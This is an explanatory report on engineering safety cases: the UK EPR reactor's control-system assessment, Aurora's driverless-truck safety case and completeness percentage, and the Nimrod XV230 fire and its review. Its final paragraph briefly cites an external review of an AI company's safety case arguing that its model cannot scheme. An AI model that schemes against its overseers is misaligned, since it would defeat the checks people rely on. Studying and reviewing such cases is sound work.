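Other regulators had similar objections. In the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (November 2009), the French nuclear regulator, ASN, and its British and Finnish counterparts stated that the original design did not comply with the principle of independence. A safety system that protects against the failure of a control system should not fail along with it, and the EPR's systems had too many complex connections to rule that out. The companies had by then agreed to change the architecture. The regulators expected similar but not identical solutions in the three countries.

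AREVA responded that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. The article adds that changes were harder for the EPRs in Finland and France, where construction was well advanced.

For the UK EPR, EDF and AREVA agreed to make network communication one-way, from the main protection system outwards, and to add Class 1 displays and manual controls. They also lowered both reliability claims and added the Non-Computerised Safety System (NCSS):

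| System | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| NCSS | Not in the design | 10⁻³ |
| Simple product | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The product is the same as before, but the new arrangement is much less vulnerable to a fault shared by the two computer platforms. With the same one-in-a-million probability of a shared fault, the revised figures give a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ that both computers fail. If the NCSS is independent of them and can respond to the event in question, all three fail together about twice in a billion demands. The original pair would have failed together about once in a million demands, or 500 times as often.

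The Non-Computerised Safety System (NCSS) has four sets of equipment, one in each division of the plant, and acts when two of the four signal for action. Its safety functions use relatively simple digital and analogue electronics. Despite its name, the system also has computerised components, but these only raise alarms and record data.

The failure of a component that all three systems use could still disable them together. ONR therefore asked for evidence about shared sensors, the modules that process their signals, and the modules that pass commands to pumps and valves. EDF and AREVA eventually proposed using different types of module for different lines of protection.

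### Resolution plans for 31 issues

GDA was originally due to finish by mid-2011. About halfway through, it became clear that some technical issues would take longer, according to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011). In December 2011 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave the UK EPR interim acceptance with 31 GDA Issues still open, six of them about control and instrumentation. ONR (2011) wrote to the companies that their resolution plans had persuaded it that they could resolve every issue.

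EDF and AREVA had to write such a plan for each issue. Each plan set out the work, the documents they would deliver, the methods, a timetable with milestones, and the effect on the rest of the safety case. ONR reviewed the drafts and asked for changes until it considered each plan "credible", meaning that it gave persuasive reasons to expect the work to be sufficient and on time. These plans are close to the success argument in Assurance Based Development, except that an outsider had to accept them.

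The plans could change. The plan for showing that the protection systems differed enough from each other originally listed four documents, but the companies delivered eight after the plan was revised and ONR asked further questions.

| Control-system issue | What was missing | What closed the issue | What remained for the licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NCSS | Details of its design | An outline safety case and supporting documents | The final design, its reliability and its response times |
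| Independent checks on the main protection system | An agreed programme | Pilot studies and a programme | The tests and software analysis themselves |
| The trail from claims to evidence | Clear links between them | A table of 6 high-level claims and 40 key claims | Details from the finished design |
| "Smart" devices, which contain their own software | A method of justifying them | A method, with trials on a temperature transmitter and a chart recorder | Justifications for the devices in the plant |
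| An obsolete version of SPPA-T2000 | A safety case for its replacement | An impact assessment and an outline safety case | Hardware reliability of the final design |
| The overall architecture | Evidence of reliability and independence | Methods, first analyses and design changes | Completed analyses |

The smart devices show why ONR wanted at least a method at this stage. A manufacturer may refuse to disclose how its device works, and ONR knew from experience that justifying a device takes a long time. A licensee that started late could end up with an installed sensor and no evidence that its software was sound. EDF and AREVA had wanted to leave the subject out of GDA because they thought it too detailed.

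To close an issue, ONR's staff had to confirm in writing that they had received and reviewed everything in the plan, that the companies had answered all technical queries and identified all relevant design changes, and that the response was adequate. An internal panel then had to agree. ONR closed the first issue on 28 March 2012 and the last on 7 December, and gave final acceptance on 13 December. By then, GDA as a whole had led to 82 changes in the UK EPR design.

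### Tests that match the new claims

The lower reliability claims were also easier to test. The agreed programme for the main protection system includes 46,500 statistical tests on equipment representing one of its four divisions, plus a few thousand on the others. At 99% confidence, the constant in the 3/*p* rule rises from 3 to 4.6, so a claim of 10⁻⁴ needs about 46,000 tests without a failure. The original claim of 10⁻⁵ would have needed 460,000. For SPPA-T2000, the companies committed to 500 tests, which is enough for the new claim of 10⁻² at the same confidence. The old claim would have needed about 46,000. These figures assume that the tests resemble real demands.

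The programme also checks the compiler, which the heart pump team had to trust. A separate tool will translate the finished program back into the original language, using different algorithms from the compiler's, and report any differences.

Close-out analyses revealed further problems in the design. EDF and AREVA compared Teleperm XS with the new version of SPPA-T2000 and found that they shared hardware and software components. The companies proposed to replace firmware in Teleperm XS and a network chip in SPPA-T2000, and ruled out two other parts. ONR had already warned that replacing the obsolete version might give both platforms the same kind of network, so an upgrade unrelated to safety could have weakened the argument for independence.

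Another analysis showed that a few functions of the main protection system missed their hardware reliability targets. One was the automatic shutdown that triggers when the reactor gets too close to a state in which steam insulates the fuel from the cooling water. The companies committed to changing the design or the routine tests. More frequent tests help because a fault in a standby circuit stays hidden until the next test. If such faults occur at a rate *λ* and the tests are a time *T* apart, the circuit is out of action for an average of about *λT*/2 of the time, so testing twice as often halves its downtime.

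### Evidence that ONR left for later

The safety case for the NCSS could not be complete in 2012 because nobody had yet built the system. ONR says the final version has to wait until the first system has gone through its factory tests. The reliability figures available during GDA came from existing modules that the supplier still had to develop further. ONR's inspector also left the licensee to determine how a loss of power inside the NCSS would affect plant safety, and how operators would reset a function after it had acted. Both answers were due before the safety equipment reached the site.

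The detailed comparison of the NCSS with the two computer platforms was due by the same point. At final acceptance, the claim that the backup was independent of the computers therefore rested on selection criteria, the choice of technology and the companies' commitments. ONR was highly confident that the architecture would need no further significant changes. That is plausible, since simple electronics are unlikely to share a software fault with a computer, but the missing comparison concerned independence, the issue that had started the dispute.

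When British documents did not exist yet, EDF and AREVA sometimes supplied documents from Flamanville 3, the EPR under construction in France. For example, inspectors read samples of its protection software. The samples could show them how the developers worked, but not whether the British software would be correct.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is using similar conditions for a newer design, the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor. The control-system report in ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* found no fundamental safety shortfalls at Step 2 that could prevent construction, provided that suitable evidence follows. The plans for that evidence cover both safety and cybersecurity, including ways to find vulnerabilities that developers introduce while writing the software. The condition should be taken seriously because HSE saw no reason in the UK EPR's control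 systems to keep that reactor out of Step 4 in 2009, yet Step 4 produced six issues that blocked final acceptance.

### Who found the gaps

The NCSS is weak evidence that writing a safety case leads designers to find their own omissions. EDF and AREVA's case contained the reliability claims, but the regulator challenged them, suggested the remedy and could refuse acceptance. AREVA was also already providing a hardware backup in Finland, so the idea was not new. It is unclear whether the companies would have added one to the British design without pressure from the regulator.

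The written case made the regulator's work easier. Inspectors could compare the claimed figure of 10⁻⁵ with a published limit, which they could not have done if the claim had only been that the system was "highly reliable". They might have noticed the excessive connections from the system diagrams alone.

A different GDA Issue supports the method better. ONR found that the designers had no adequate safety case for the loss of essential support systems, such as electrical power, ventilation and cooling water. These systems also affect independence, because separate computers can fail together if they share ventilation. ONR asked for a case that would either show that the existing design was adequate or justify changing it. While preparing it, EDF and AREVA themselves identified a long list of changes, including a new air-conditioning system for the main control room and an extra storey on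 two of the safeguard buildings, which house safety equipment. The redesigned ventilation in turn needed two new Class 1 control systems. Preparing the case therefore exposed missing requirements before construction of the buildings began.

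## The safety case for Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora Innovation is a Pittsburgh company that makes a self-driving system for heavy trucks. Its *Third Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) points out that Texas law already allowed vehicles to run without a human driver. Aurora's own executives, rather than a regulator, therefore decided when the safety case was good enough. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, could withhold acceptance of the UK EPR until EDF and AREVA had closed every GDA Issue. From 2023, Aurora also told its shareholders what percentage of its safety case was complete.

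### How Aurora closes a claim

Aurora has published the top four levels of its Safety Case Framework, a general argument from which it derives a separate safety case for each vehicle and use. The main claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Slides by Aurora (2024) put the total at 460 claims, under five main sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | What it means | Claims |
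|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe when everything works normally | 239 |
| Fail-safe | The vehicle is acceptably safe when something breaks | 45 |
| Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and resolves every safety issue it finds that poses an unreasonable risk | 57 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
| Trustworthy | The company is trustworthy | 40 |

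The last sub-claim in Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) covers safety culture, outside review, and engagement with the public and the government. It has almost as many claims as the sub-claim about faults and failures, such as brake failure, so a simple count of claims would give the two nearly equal weight.

To write a specific case, Aurora picks the claims that apply. Aurora (2022) needed about 200 claims for driving with an operator at the wheel and almost 500 for driving without one. Some claims no longer apply without an operator, such as the claim that only qualified operators have access to the keys. Aurora assigns each applicable claim to a team, which has to produce evidence for it. This includes test results and specifications, plus records showing that both were produced systematically and with enough independent review. Aurora then assesses whether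 the evidence is enough to support the claim.

According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), if the system meets a requirement in testing, Aurora updates the evidence and closes the claim. If it fails, the company has to resolve the risk, mitigate it, or have its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, accept it. A failed test is evidence against a claim, though accepting some risks is reasonable because no truck is perfectly safe. An outsider who reads that the case is complete can't tell how many claims passed their tests and how many risks the board accepted.

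Aurora looks for missing requirements mainly through hazard analysis. It sorts driving scenarios by whether its engineers know about them and whether the truck can handle them. Ice is a known problem that the system can't handle, so Aurora doesn't send trucks out when roads are icy. Scenarios that nobody has thought of are harder to address. Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry something as long as a windmill blade, so the self-driving system fails to track it properly. Engineers search for such scenarios through brainstorming, road and track tests, and simulation. Until they find one, the safety case has no claim about it, and no measure of the case's completeness can include it.

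### The Autonomy Readiness Measure

Aurora calls its percentage the Autonomy Readiness Measure (ARM). Aurora's *First Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) defines it as a weighted measure of completeness across all claims in the safety case for the first route, from Dallas to Houston. The letter also calls it the percentage of work needed to get from "Feature Complete", when the system had all its planned driving capabilities, to "Aurora Driver Ready", when it could safely drive with nobody on board. These definitions don't quite agree, because ARM already stood at 44% when Aurora reached Feature Complete, so it must include earlier work.

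| Date | ARM | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | 44% | Refinement and validation of the driving system |
| 30 June 2023 | 65% | Mostly validation of normal driving |
| 30 September 2023 | 84% | Some software claims, and three claims that needed an unfinished truck |
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% | Claims about the driving system and the truck |
| End of October 2024 | 97% | Final validation and the decision to launch |
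| February 2025 | 99% | The last software and vehicle claims |
| April 2025 | 100% | Nothing, for this route and these conditions |

Aurora's definitions don't give the weights, but two of its statements suggest that some claims counted more than others. In November 2023, it had three vehicle claims left that depended on the unfinished truck. In its *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024), Aurora said it had originally estimated that the truck's claims would make up about the last 5% of ARM. If those three claims were the whole 5%, each counted nearly eight times as much as the average claim, because three claims are only 0.7% of the total of 460.

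### Why the launch moved to April 2025

In May 2023, Aurora planned to have its driving system ready by the end of that year and to launch a driverless service by the end of 2024. Much of the remaining work concerned events too rare to wait for on the road, so Aurora was creating tens of thousands of simulated tests, according to its *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023). It based them on unusual events its trucks had met and on the US government's classification of crashes. It staged other encounters, such as a pedestrian lying in the road, on test tracks.

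Aurora also simulated fatal collisions that happened on the route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of the 32 cases, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. Even if the simulations were perfectly accurate and the 29 cases were a random sample, the 3/*n* rule would support only a claim that the system fails in fewer than about one in ten such situations. The cases are also all ones in which human drivers failed. A self-driving system may fail in situations that people find easy, and few of those appear in records of human crashes.

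By November 2023, a few software claims had slipped to around the end of March 2024. Aurora decided not to assign more people to them because it did not expect them to delay the launch. The three truck claims needed tests on a truck that Aurora's manufacturing partners were still developing, so more engineers at Aurora could not have produced the evidence. In February 2024 the company gave up the separate date for the driving system and merged that milestone with the launch.

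ARM had risen by 49 points in nine and a half months. The last seven points took 15 months, although at the earlier pace ARM would have reached 100% by about the end of February 2024. In May 2024, Aurora still expected to launch at the end of the year (Aurora, 2024). According to Aurora's *Preparing for Driverless Operations*, which gives the October figure of 97%, the company still had to complete its final validation, close the case and formally decide to launch. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gives ARM as 99% and April as the planned launch date.

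According to Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the company closed the remaining software and vehicle claims in April and began regular driverless deliveries on 27 April. It had missed a date it had repeated to investors for well over a year, and it did not launch with the case 97% or 99% complete. This is some evidence that the safety case constrained the company, although the software or the truck might have been late even without it.

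The 100% also applied to a much narrower set of conditions than "public roads" suggests. At launch, Aurora had validated the system only for daytime and clear weather, with two types of trailer. The March safety report lists night driving and light to medium rain among the conditions Aurora expected to cover at launch or later in 2025.

### An observer in the driver's seat

In May 2025, less than a month after the launch, PACCAR asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which makes the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using, made the request because the trucks contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed to seat an observer there but maintained that its testing and analysis had shown the truck to be safe without one. The system continued to do all the driving.

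The request shows that the manufacturer wanted a precaution that Aurora's completed safety case had not called for, but it does not show that the trucks were unsafe. In February 2024 Aurora planned to close its remaining claims on the final version of the truck, yet some parts were still prototypes 15 months later. Nobody has published which claims covered those parts or what evidence closed them, so it is unclear whether they were among the three claims that had waited for the truck.

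An observer also changes the safety argument because a person within reach of the wheel could intervene at the wrong moment, a hazard that an empty cab does not have.

### How a case can be 98% complete and unsafe

A main claim usually needs all of its sub-claims to be true, so it can be false even when a high percentage of them are closed. For example, a hypothetical truck has a target of at most 10 serious crashes per billion miles, and its safety case has 50 lowest-level claims, one for each hazard. The team has closed 49 of them, or 98%, by showing that each of those hazards causes at most 0.1 serious crashes per billion miles, or at most 4.9 in total. The claim about people lying in the lane at night is still open.

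Suppose the truck meets such a person once every 10 million miles, or 100 times per billion miles. The 49 closed claims leave room for 5.1 more crashes, so the truck must hit the person in no more than about 5% of encounters:

- if it hits 2% of them, the total is 4.9 + 2 = 6.9 crashes, and the truck meets its target;
- if it hits half of them, the total is 4.9 + 50 = 54.9 crashes, more than five times the target.

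The 49 closed claims contain no information about which of these is true.

Weighting the claims can help, depending on what the weights represent. If the team weights each claim by its share of the permitted risk, the closed claims account for 4.9 of the 10 crashes and the case is 49% complete. If it weights them by work, the open claim may add little to the total, because about 59 clean trials on a test track would settle it by the 3/*p* rule. Aurora's description of ARM as a percentage of work suggests that it weights claims by work. Such a measure can help managers plan, but it gives little indication of how dangerous the truck would be if it drove today.

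A percentage also falls when a team finds gaps. If the engineers discover two more hazards and add a claim for each, the score drops from 49 out of 50 to 49 out of 52, or 94%, even though the truck is just as safe and the argument is better. A team that has promised investors steady progress therefore has a reason not to look too hard for hazards, or to merge new ones into existing claims. None of the ARM values Aurora reported was lower than the one before, but it may still have found new gaps, since progress on other claims could have offset them. Its number of claims for driverless operation fell from almost 500 in 2022 to 460 in 2024, though this may only reflect the removal of duplicates.

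Rotable's count of 80 items of evidence has a similar problem, because it treats every item alike. In both cases, a list of the open claims, with the worst plausible consequence if each were false, would be more useful than a percentage. Aurora came closest to this in November 2023, when it told shareholders that three claims remained open pending the truck.

### New routes, weather and trucks

Because the closed case covered one route in good conditions, every expansion needs new evidence. Aurora compares each new route with the existing ones and adds tests for the differences. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on engineers recognising which differences matter. For example, a route with more crosswinds could affect steering claims that nobody thought to reopen.

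Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) describes plans to run driverless trucks in rain and heavy wind, and from Fort Worth to El Paso and on to Phoenix, by the end of 2025. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that driverless trucks began running the 600 miles west from Fort Worth to El Paso in October.

Aurora then had to divide its trucks between validation and deliveries. At launch, it expected to be running "tens of trucks" by the end of 2025. It reached ten in December, and according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), it cut that number in early 2026, partly to free capacity for validating routes. In February it started supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo to validate that route for driverless use.

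Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes its next fleet, which is based on the International LT, a truck from a different manufacturer, and uses the second generation of Aurora's hardware. Aurora (2026) announced the launch of this fleet in July and said it could put hundreds of driverless trucks on the road that year. The safety case no longer has to cover PACCAR's prototype parts, but it also loses any evidence from testing PACCAR's trucks, so Aurora needs new support for its claims about braking, steering and power.

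California is another new setting. Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). Kodiak also publishes a percentage for its long-haul safety case, which was at 93% in September, with a driverless launch planned by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). Aurora needed another 15 months after reaching 93%, though the two companies may not be counting the same things.

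### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, first published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020. It requires a developer to write a safety case, but does not prescribe a design, a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. The developer has to define acceptable safety and defend that definition. The standard has long lists of topics and common mistakes for the case to address, and the developer must justify leaving out a required topic that doesn't apply. These lists can help expose gaps because they come from outside the project and can include hazards that its engineers overlooked.

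UL 4600 also calls for assessment by people independent of the developers, and for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show a claim has become false. For example, if the case relies on trucks braking hard at most once in 10,000 miles and the fleet starts braking hard twice as often, the team has to reopen that claim, even if the case was complete at launch. Aurora tracks hard braking this way and uses such indicators as evidence for many claims. Its safety report lists UL 4600 among the standards that apply to self-driving technology.

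In June 2024 Aurora commissioned TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to audit its safety management system, the policies and procedures by which it makes decisions about risk. Over two months the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed the chief executive and a random selection of employees. According to Aurora, they concluded that the system went beyond industry guidance. This supports some of the safety case's claims about the company, but not the claim that a truck will stop for a person in its lane.

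Aurora also has an advisory board of outside safety experts, and it briefed federal and state officials before the launch. No independent assessment of the full safety case is public. The ARM figures are Aurora's own, and the company raised $853 million from investors in the third quarter of 2023 while it was reporting rapid progress towards launch.

The driving record is easier for outsiders to check than the argument, but it is still short. In October 2025 Aurora reported more than 100,000 driverless miles without a collision it attributed to its system. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) gives a total of 440,000 miles by June 2026. These are presumably driverless miles, since Aurora's trucks had already passed three million commercial miles, nearly all supervised, by May 2025. Even if all 440,000 miles were free of such collisions, they would only support a claim that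 the collision rate is below one per 147,000 miles. The fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate is below one per 100 million miles.

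## The Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case left hazards open

Aurora closed the last claims in its safety case before it ran trucks without drivers. By contrast, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) accepted the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft even though the engineers who wrote it had left 40% of the hazards open. One of those hazards was a hot pipe that ran close to fuel. On 2 September 2006, the pipe started a fire on Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

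The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concludes that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Both critics and supporters of safety cases therefore cite the Review.

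### Two modifications and a fire

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter service, in 1969. The cross-feed duct, the pipe that caused the fire, carried hot air from one engine to start the others. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an extra cooling system that used the same hot air, so the duct stayed hot during flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent mid-air refuelling equipment.

During refuelling, a tank could overflow through a valve. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage, seep in through joints and seals, and reach the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment containing part of the duct. Haddon-Cave considers this the most likely source of the fuel, followed by a leaking coupling between two fuel pipes.

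If the fuel came from an overflow, every part of the aircraft worked as its designers intended. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air safety regulator, puts the chance that nothing failed at about even or better. An argument that every component was reliable could therefore have been true without identifying the risk of this fire. Finding that risk required someone to look at the compartment as a whole and consider what could happen when fuel and a hot pipe shared it.

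### Where the open hazard should have led to work

BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case from 2001. The MOD's Nimrod Integrated Project Team carried out the third, which ended in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The Military Aviation Authority confirms the 40% and gives the other figure as "over 30%". The two shares do not add up to 70% because some hazards, including the duct fire (Hazard H73), were in both groups.

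Recording H73 as open was accurate. After that, there were at least seven points at which the entry should have led to work:

1. BAE's engineers did not properly assess H73. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for "further work", with no definite task that somebody could carry out, such as measuring the duct's surface temperature in flight.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified.
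3. The MOD team had given the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. It didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and signed the work off.
4. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting and later signed the work off too, without having read any of the reports.
5. The MOD team then had to decide what to do about the remaining hazards. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not.
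6. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call".
7. Few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, knew that the safety case existed. Full access was possible only from one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, so the crews and mechanics were in no position to correct it.

The fifth point damaged the record most. When a hazard is left open, a later reader can see that work remains. Once the team called H73 tolerable, the gap disappeared from the list, although nobody had produced the missing assessment. Changing the label had the same effect as redrawing an unsupported claim as an assumption in GSN. Aurora's Safety Review Board can also accept a risk, which is legitimate if somebody has assessed the risk first.

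A diagram can hide open hazards even when the hazard log is accurate. Kelly warned in 2008 about arguments that claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cite the hazard log as evidence. Such a claim looks finished because it has a solution under it and no hollow diamond to mark it as undeveloped. A reader has to check the log to find out that 40% of its entries are still open.

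BAE later accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

### False claims that hid the danger

The safety case also contained statements about the aircraft that were wrong. The Military Aviation Authority lists several that concern the fire:

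| Safety case | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detects and suppresses fires in this zone | The zone had no such system |
| The duct is in use only while the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and parts of it were in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |
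| No mention of fuel overflowing and running back into the bay | Earlier flights had shown that this could happen |

The leak figure was easy to check against the actual rate of one leak a fortnight, or 26 a year. If 38 Nimrods, more than the RAF had in 2006, had flown day and night for a year, they would have logged about 333,000 hours. Flying that much, they would have had one leak every three years at the stated rate, so the real rate was at least 78 times higher. The discrepancy is smaller if the figure was meant for each coupling, because an aircraft has many couplings, but the comparison would still have been worth making.

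The effects of errors like these multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that couplings leaked ten times as often as the safety case stated, that the duct was hot all the time instead of 1% of the time, and that the nonexistent suppression system would have put out nine fires in ten. The rate of uncontrolled fires would then be 10 × 100 × 10 = 10,000 times the rate calculated from the safety case, although no single error would raise it by more than a factor of 100.

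The wrong leak rate may have led to H73 being rated "Tolerable" by making the hazard look improbable, since even a catastrophic hazard can be tolerable if it is improbable enough. Army Technology reported that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the MOD team, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". Baber also called the position of the fuel couplings, in the same compartment as a hot pipe, a "fundamental design flaw".

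According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even if there had been no fire of this kind in those 30 years, the 3/*n* rule would support only a claim that the fleet's chance of one was below about 1 in 10 per year. The aircraft as it was in 2004, with permanent refuelling equipment, had a record of only about 15 years, which raises the limit to about 1 in 5. The RAF had also been flying the Nimrods harder since the late 1990s, so the years before that were even weaker evidence.

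### The general objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the best-known critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and ignore evidence against it. An engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons why it is safe, and will be more tempted to do so if paid by the people who want to fly it.

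Leveson's other main objection, made in slides titled *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, is that safety efforts start too late and focus on compliance instead of building safety in. A team that finds a serious hazard after the design is finished can redesign the system or restrict its use, but it is usually cheapest to write what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case", which argues that something is acceptable even though it doesn't quite work as intended.

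Leveson's testimony on offshore drilling, *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* (MIT Energy Initiative), uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. Haddon-Cave largely agrees. In his speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. But he also called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and the Review recommended that the MOD keep them.

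Similar problems also occurred outside BAE and the aircraft industry. Haddon-Cave points out that Lord Cullen had heard such complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

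*DesCert* (2022) makes a different criticism, that the Nimrod's safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition sources should not meet outside the combustion chamber. An engineer inspecting the aircraft with that rule in mind might have found the problem in an afternoon. But the rule would not have helped with other kinds of hazards, and someone would still have had to act on the finding.

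It is hard to say how typical the Nimrod safety case was. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that good statistics on the effect of safety cases are difficult to obtain, partly because industries develop safety cases so differently.

### Replies to the objection

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that teams write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They are right about the timing, since several of the teams in the earlier sections wrote theirs during development. The Nimrod's safety case, however, came more than 30 years after the design.

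A participant in a 2014 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, doubted that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. He knew assessors who worked mostly with safety cases, and he saw no difference between their approach and that of civil aerospace assessors. Some companies presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems. This is one person's experience of assessors he respected, so it is weak evidence about assessors who don't read the reports.

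*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) suggests building the argument on hazard analyses done beforehand. Engineers doing a hazard analysis try to show that hazards exist, which should counteract the wish to show that the system is safe. The Nimrod case partly supports this. BAE's hazard work identified the duct fire hazard, H73, which a team looking only for evidence of safety would have left out. But the same work missed the overflow, and nobody dealt with H73 even though it had been identified.

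The most detailed recent proposal is Hawkins's 2025 method, which he wants to use to fix confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and paperwork exercises. He thinks existing notations are good enough and that the process needs to change. After each round of Kelly's six steps, the team looks for reasons the new part of the argument might be wrong, decides how to address them, and does so before developing the next level. An independent review follows, possibly several times during development, and the team updates the case when the system or its use changes.

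He also separates claims about how the system controls hazards from claims about operation and about how far to trust the evidence. This might have made the Nimrod's main dangers easier to see. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

Two of the challenges in Hawkins's insulin pump example fit the Nimrod almost exactly. One is that the design document may not describe the pump as manufactured, which corresponds to the fire suppression system that the Nimrod did not have. The other is that people may not use the pump as the user's guide describes, which corresponds to the duct that was hot throughout the flight.

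If BAE had followed Hawkins's rule about carrying out the answers first, it also could not have moved on with a note recommending further work. But the MOD team did not follow the safety management plan it already had, and there is no evidence yet on whether teams under pressure would follow the new method any better.

### What earlier writing would have prevented

An earlier safety case would have helped most with the layout of the aircraft. Suppose that in 1979 British Aerospace had an argument for the original design that included the claim that the duct was hot only while the engines started. That was probably true until the company added the cooling system. An engineer who checked this change against the argument would have seen that it would make the claim false, and could have rerouted the pipe while the design was still on paper. In 1989, a claim about spilled fuel could have led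 somebody to ask where the overflow would go.

An early safety case would have been no better on the leak rate, because engineers in 1969 had no service record and would have had to estimate it. The people who wrote the later safety case needed to look at the maintenance data and talk to the mechanics. The crews, if asked, could also have corrected the claim about the duct.

The false impression at the handover, the unread reports and the "Tolerable" label had little to do with the age of the design. The same problems could occur with a preliminary safety case for an aircraft that has not been built. In 2004, the MOD also had options short of redesigning the Nimrod. It could have stopped using the duct in flight, with some loss of cooling, or stopped refuelling in mid-air until somebody had investigated the overflow. Either step might have saved XV230. Shutting off the duct would have worked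 whether the fuel came from an overflow or a leak, so the MOD could have prevented this fire by dealing properly with H73 alone, even though nobody had identified the overflow.

For old systems, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid recommended looking for hazards, judging whether the controls are adequate, and deciding where to spend money first. They advised against reconstructing the safety case that should have existed at the start. AAPWG, a British military working group on ageing aircraft, adds that an aircraft with modifications or long service will probably need a zonal hazard analysis, which examines the whole airframe compartment by compartment and is well suited to finding hazards such as a hot pipe beside a fuel coupling.

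### Incentives and weak review

The MOD team worked in an organisation that was trying to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. A 1998 report had warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the Nimrod. According to *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the full text of the Review, management did not sufficiently heed this warning, and the conflict became markedly worse. The replacement aircraft was also late. Had it arrived on time, XV230 would probably have retired before 2006. An honest answer on H73 could have meant paying to modify an aircraft near the end of its life, or restricting its use while the RAF needed it in Iraq and Afghanistan. The team therefore had little to gain from any answer other than "Tolerable", though nobody has shown that it chose that answer for this reason.

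BAE had charged several hundred thousand pounds for the work and had a reason to present it as finished. A contract that paid for each hazard resolved, or for an honest list of those still open, would have given it less reason to hide the open ones. However, paying for each hazard resolved also rewards a contractor for calling hazards resolved when they are not.

According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), external reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias, but they are usually involved only occasionally and mostly towards the end. In the review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two people each reviewed every element of a separate branch of an AI company's argument, then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete main claim and unresolved objections. QinetiQ's failure was more basic, because it could have noticed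 that 40% of the hazards were open just by reading the reports.

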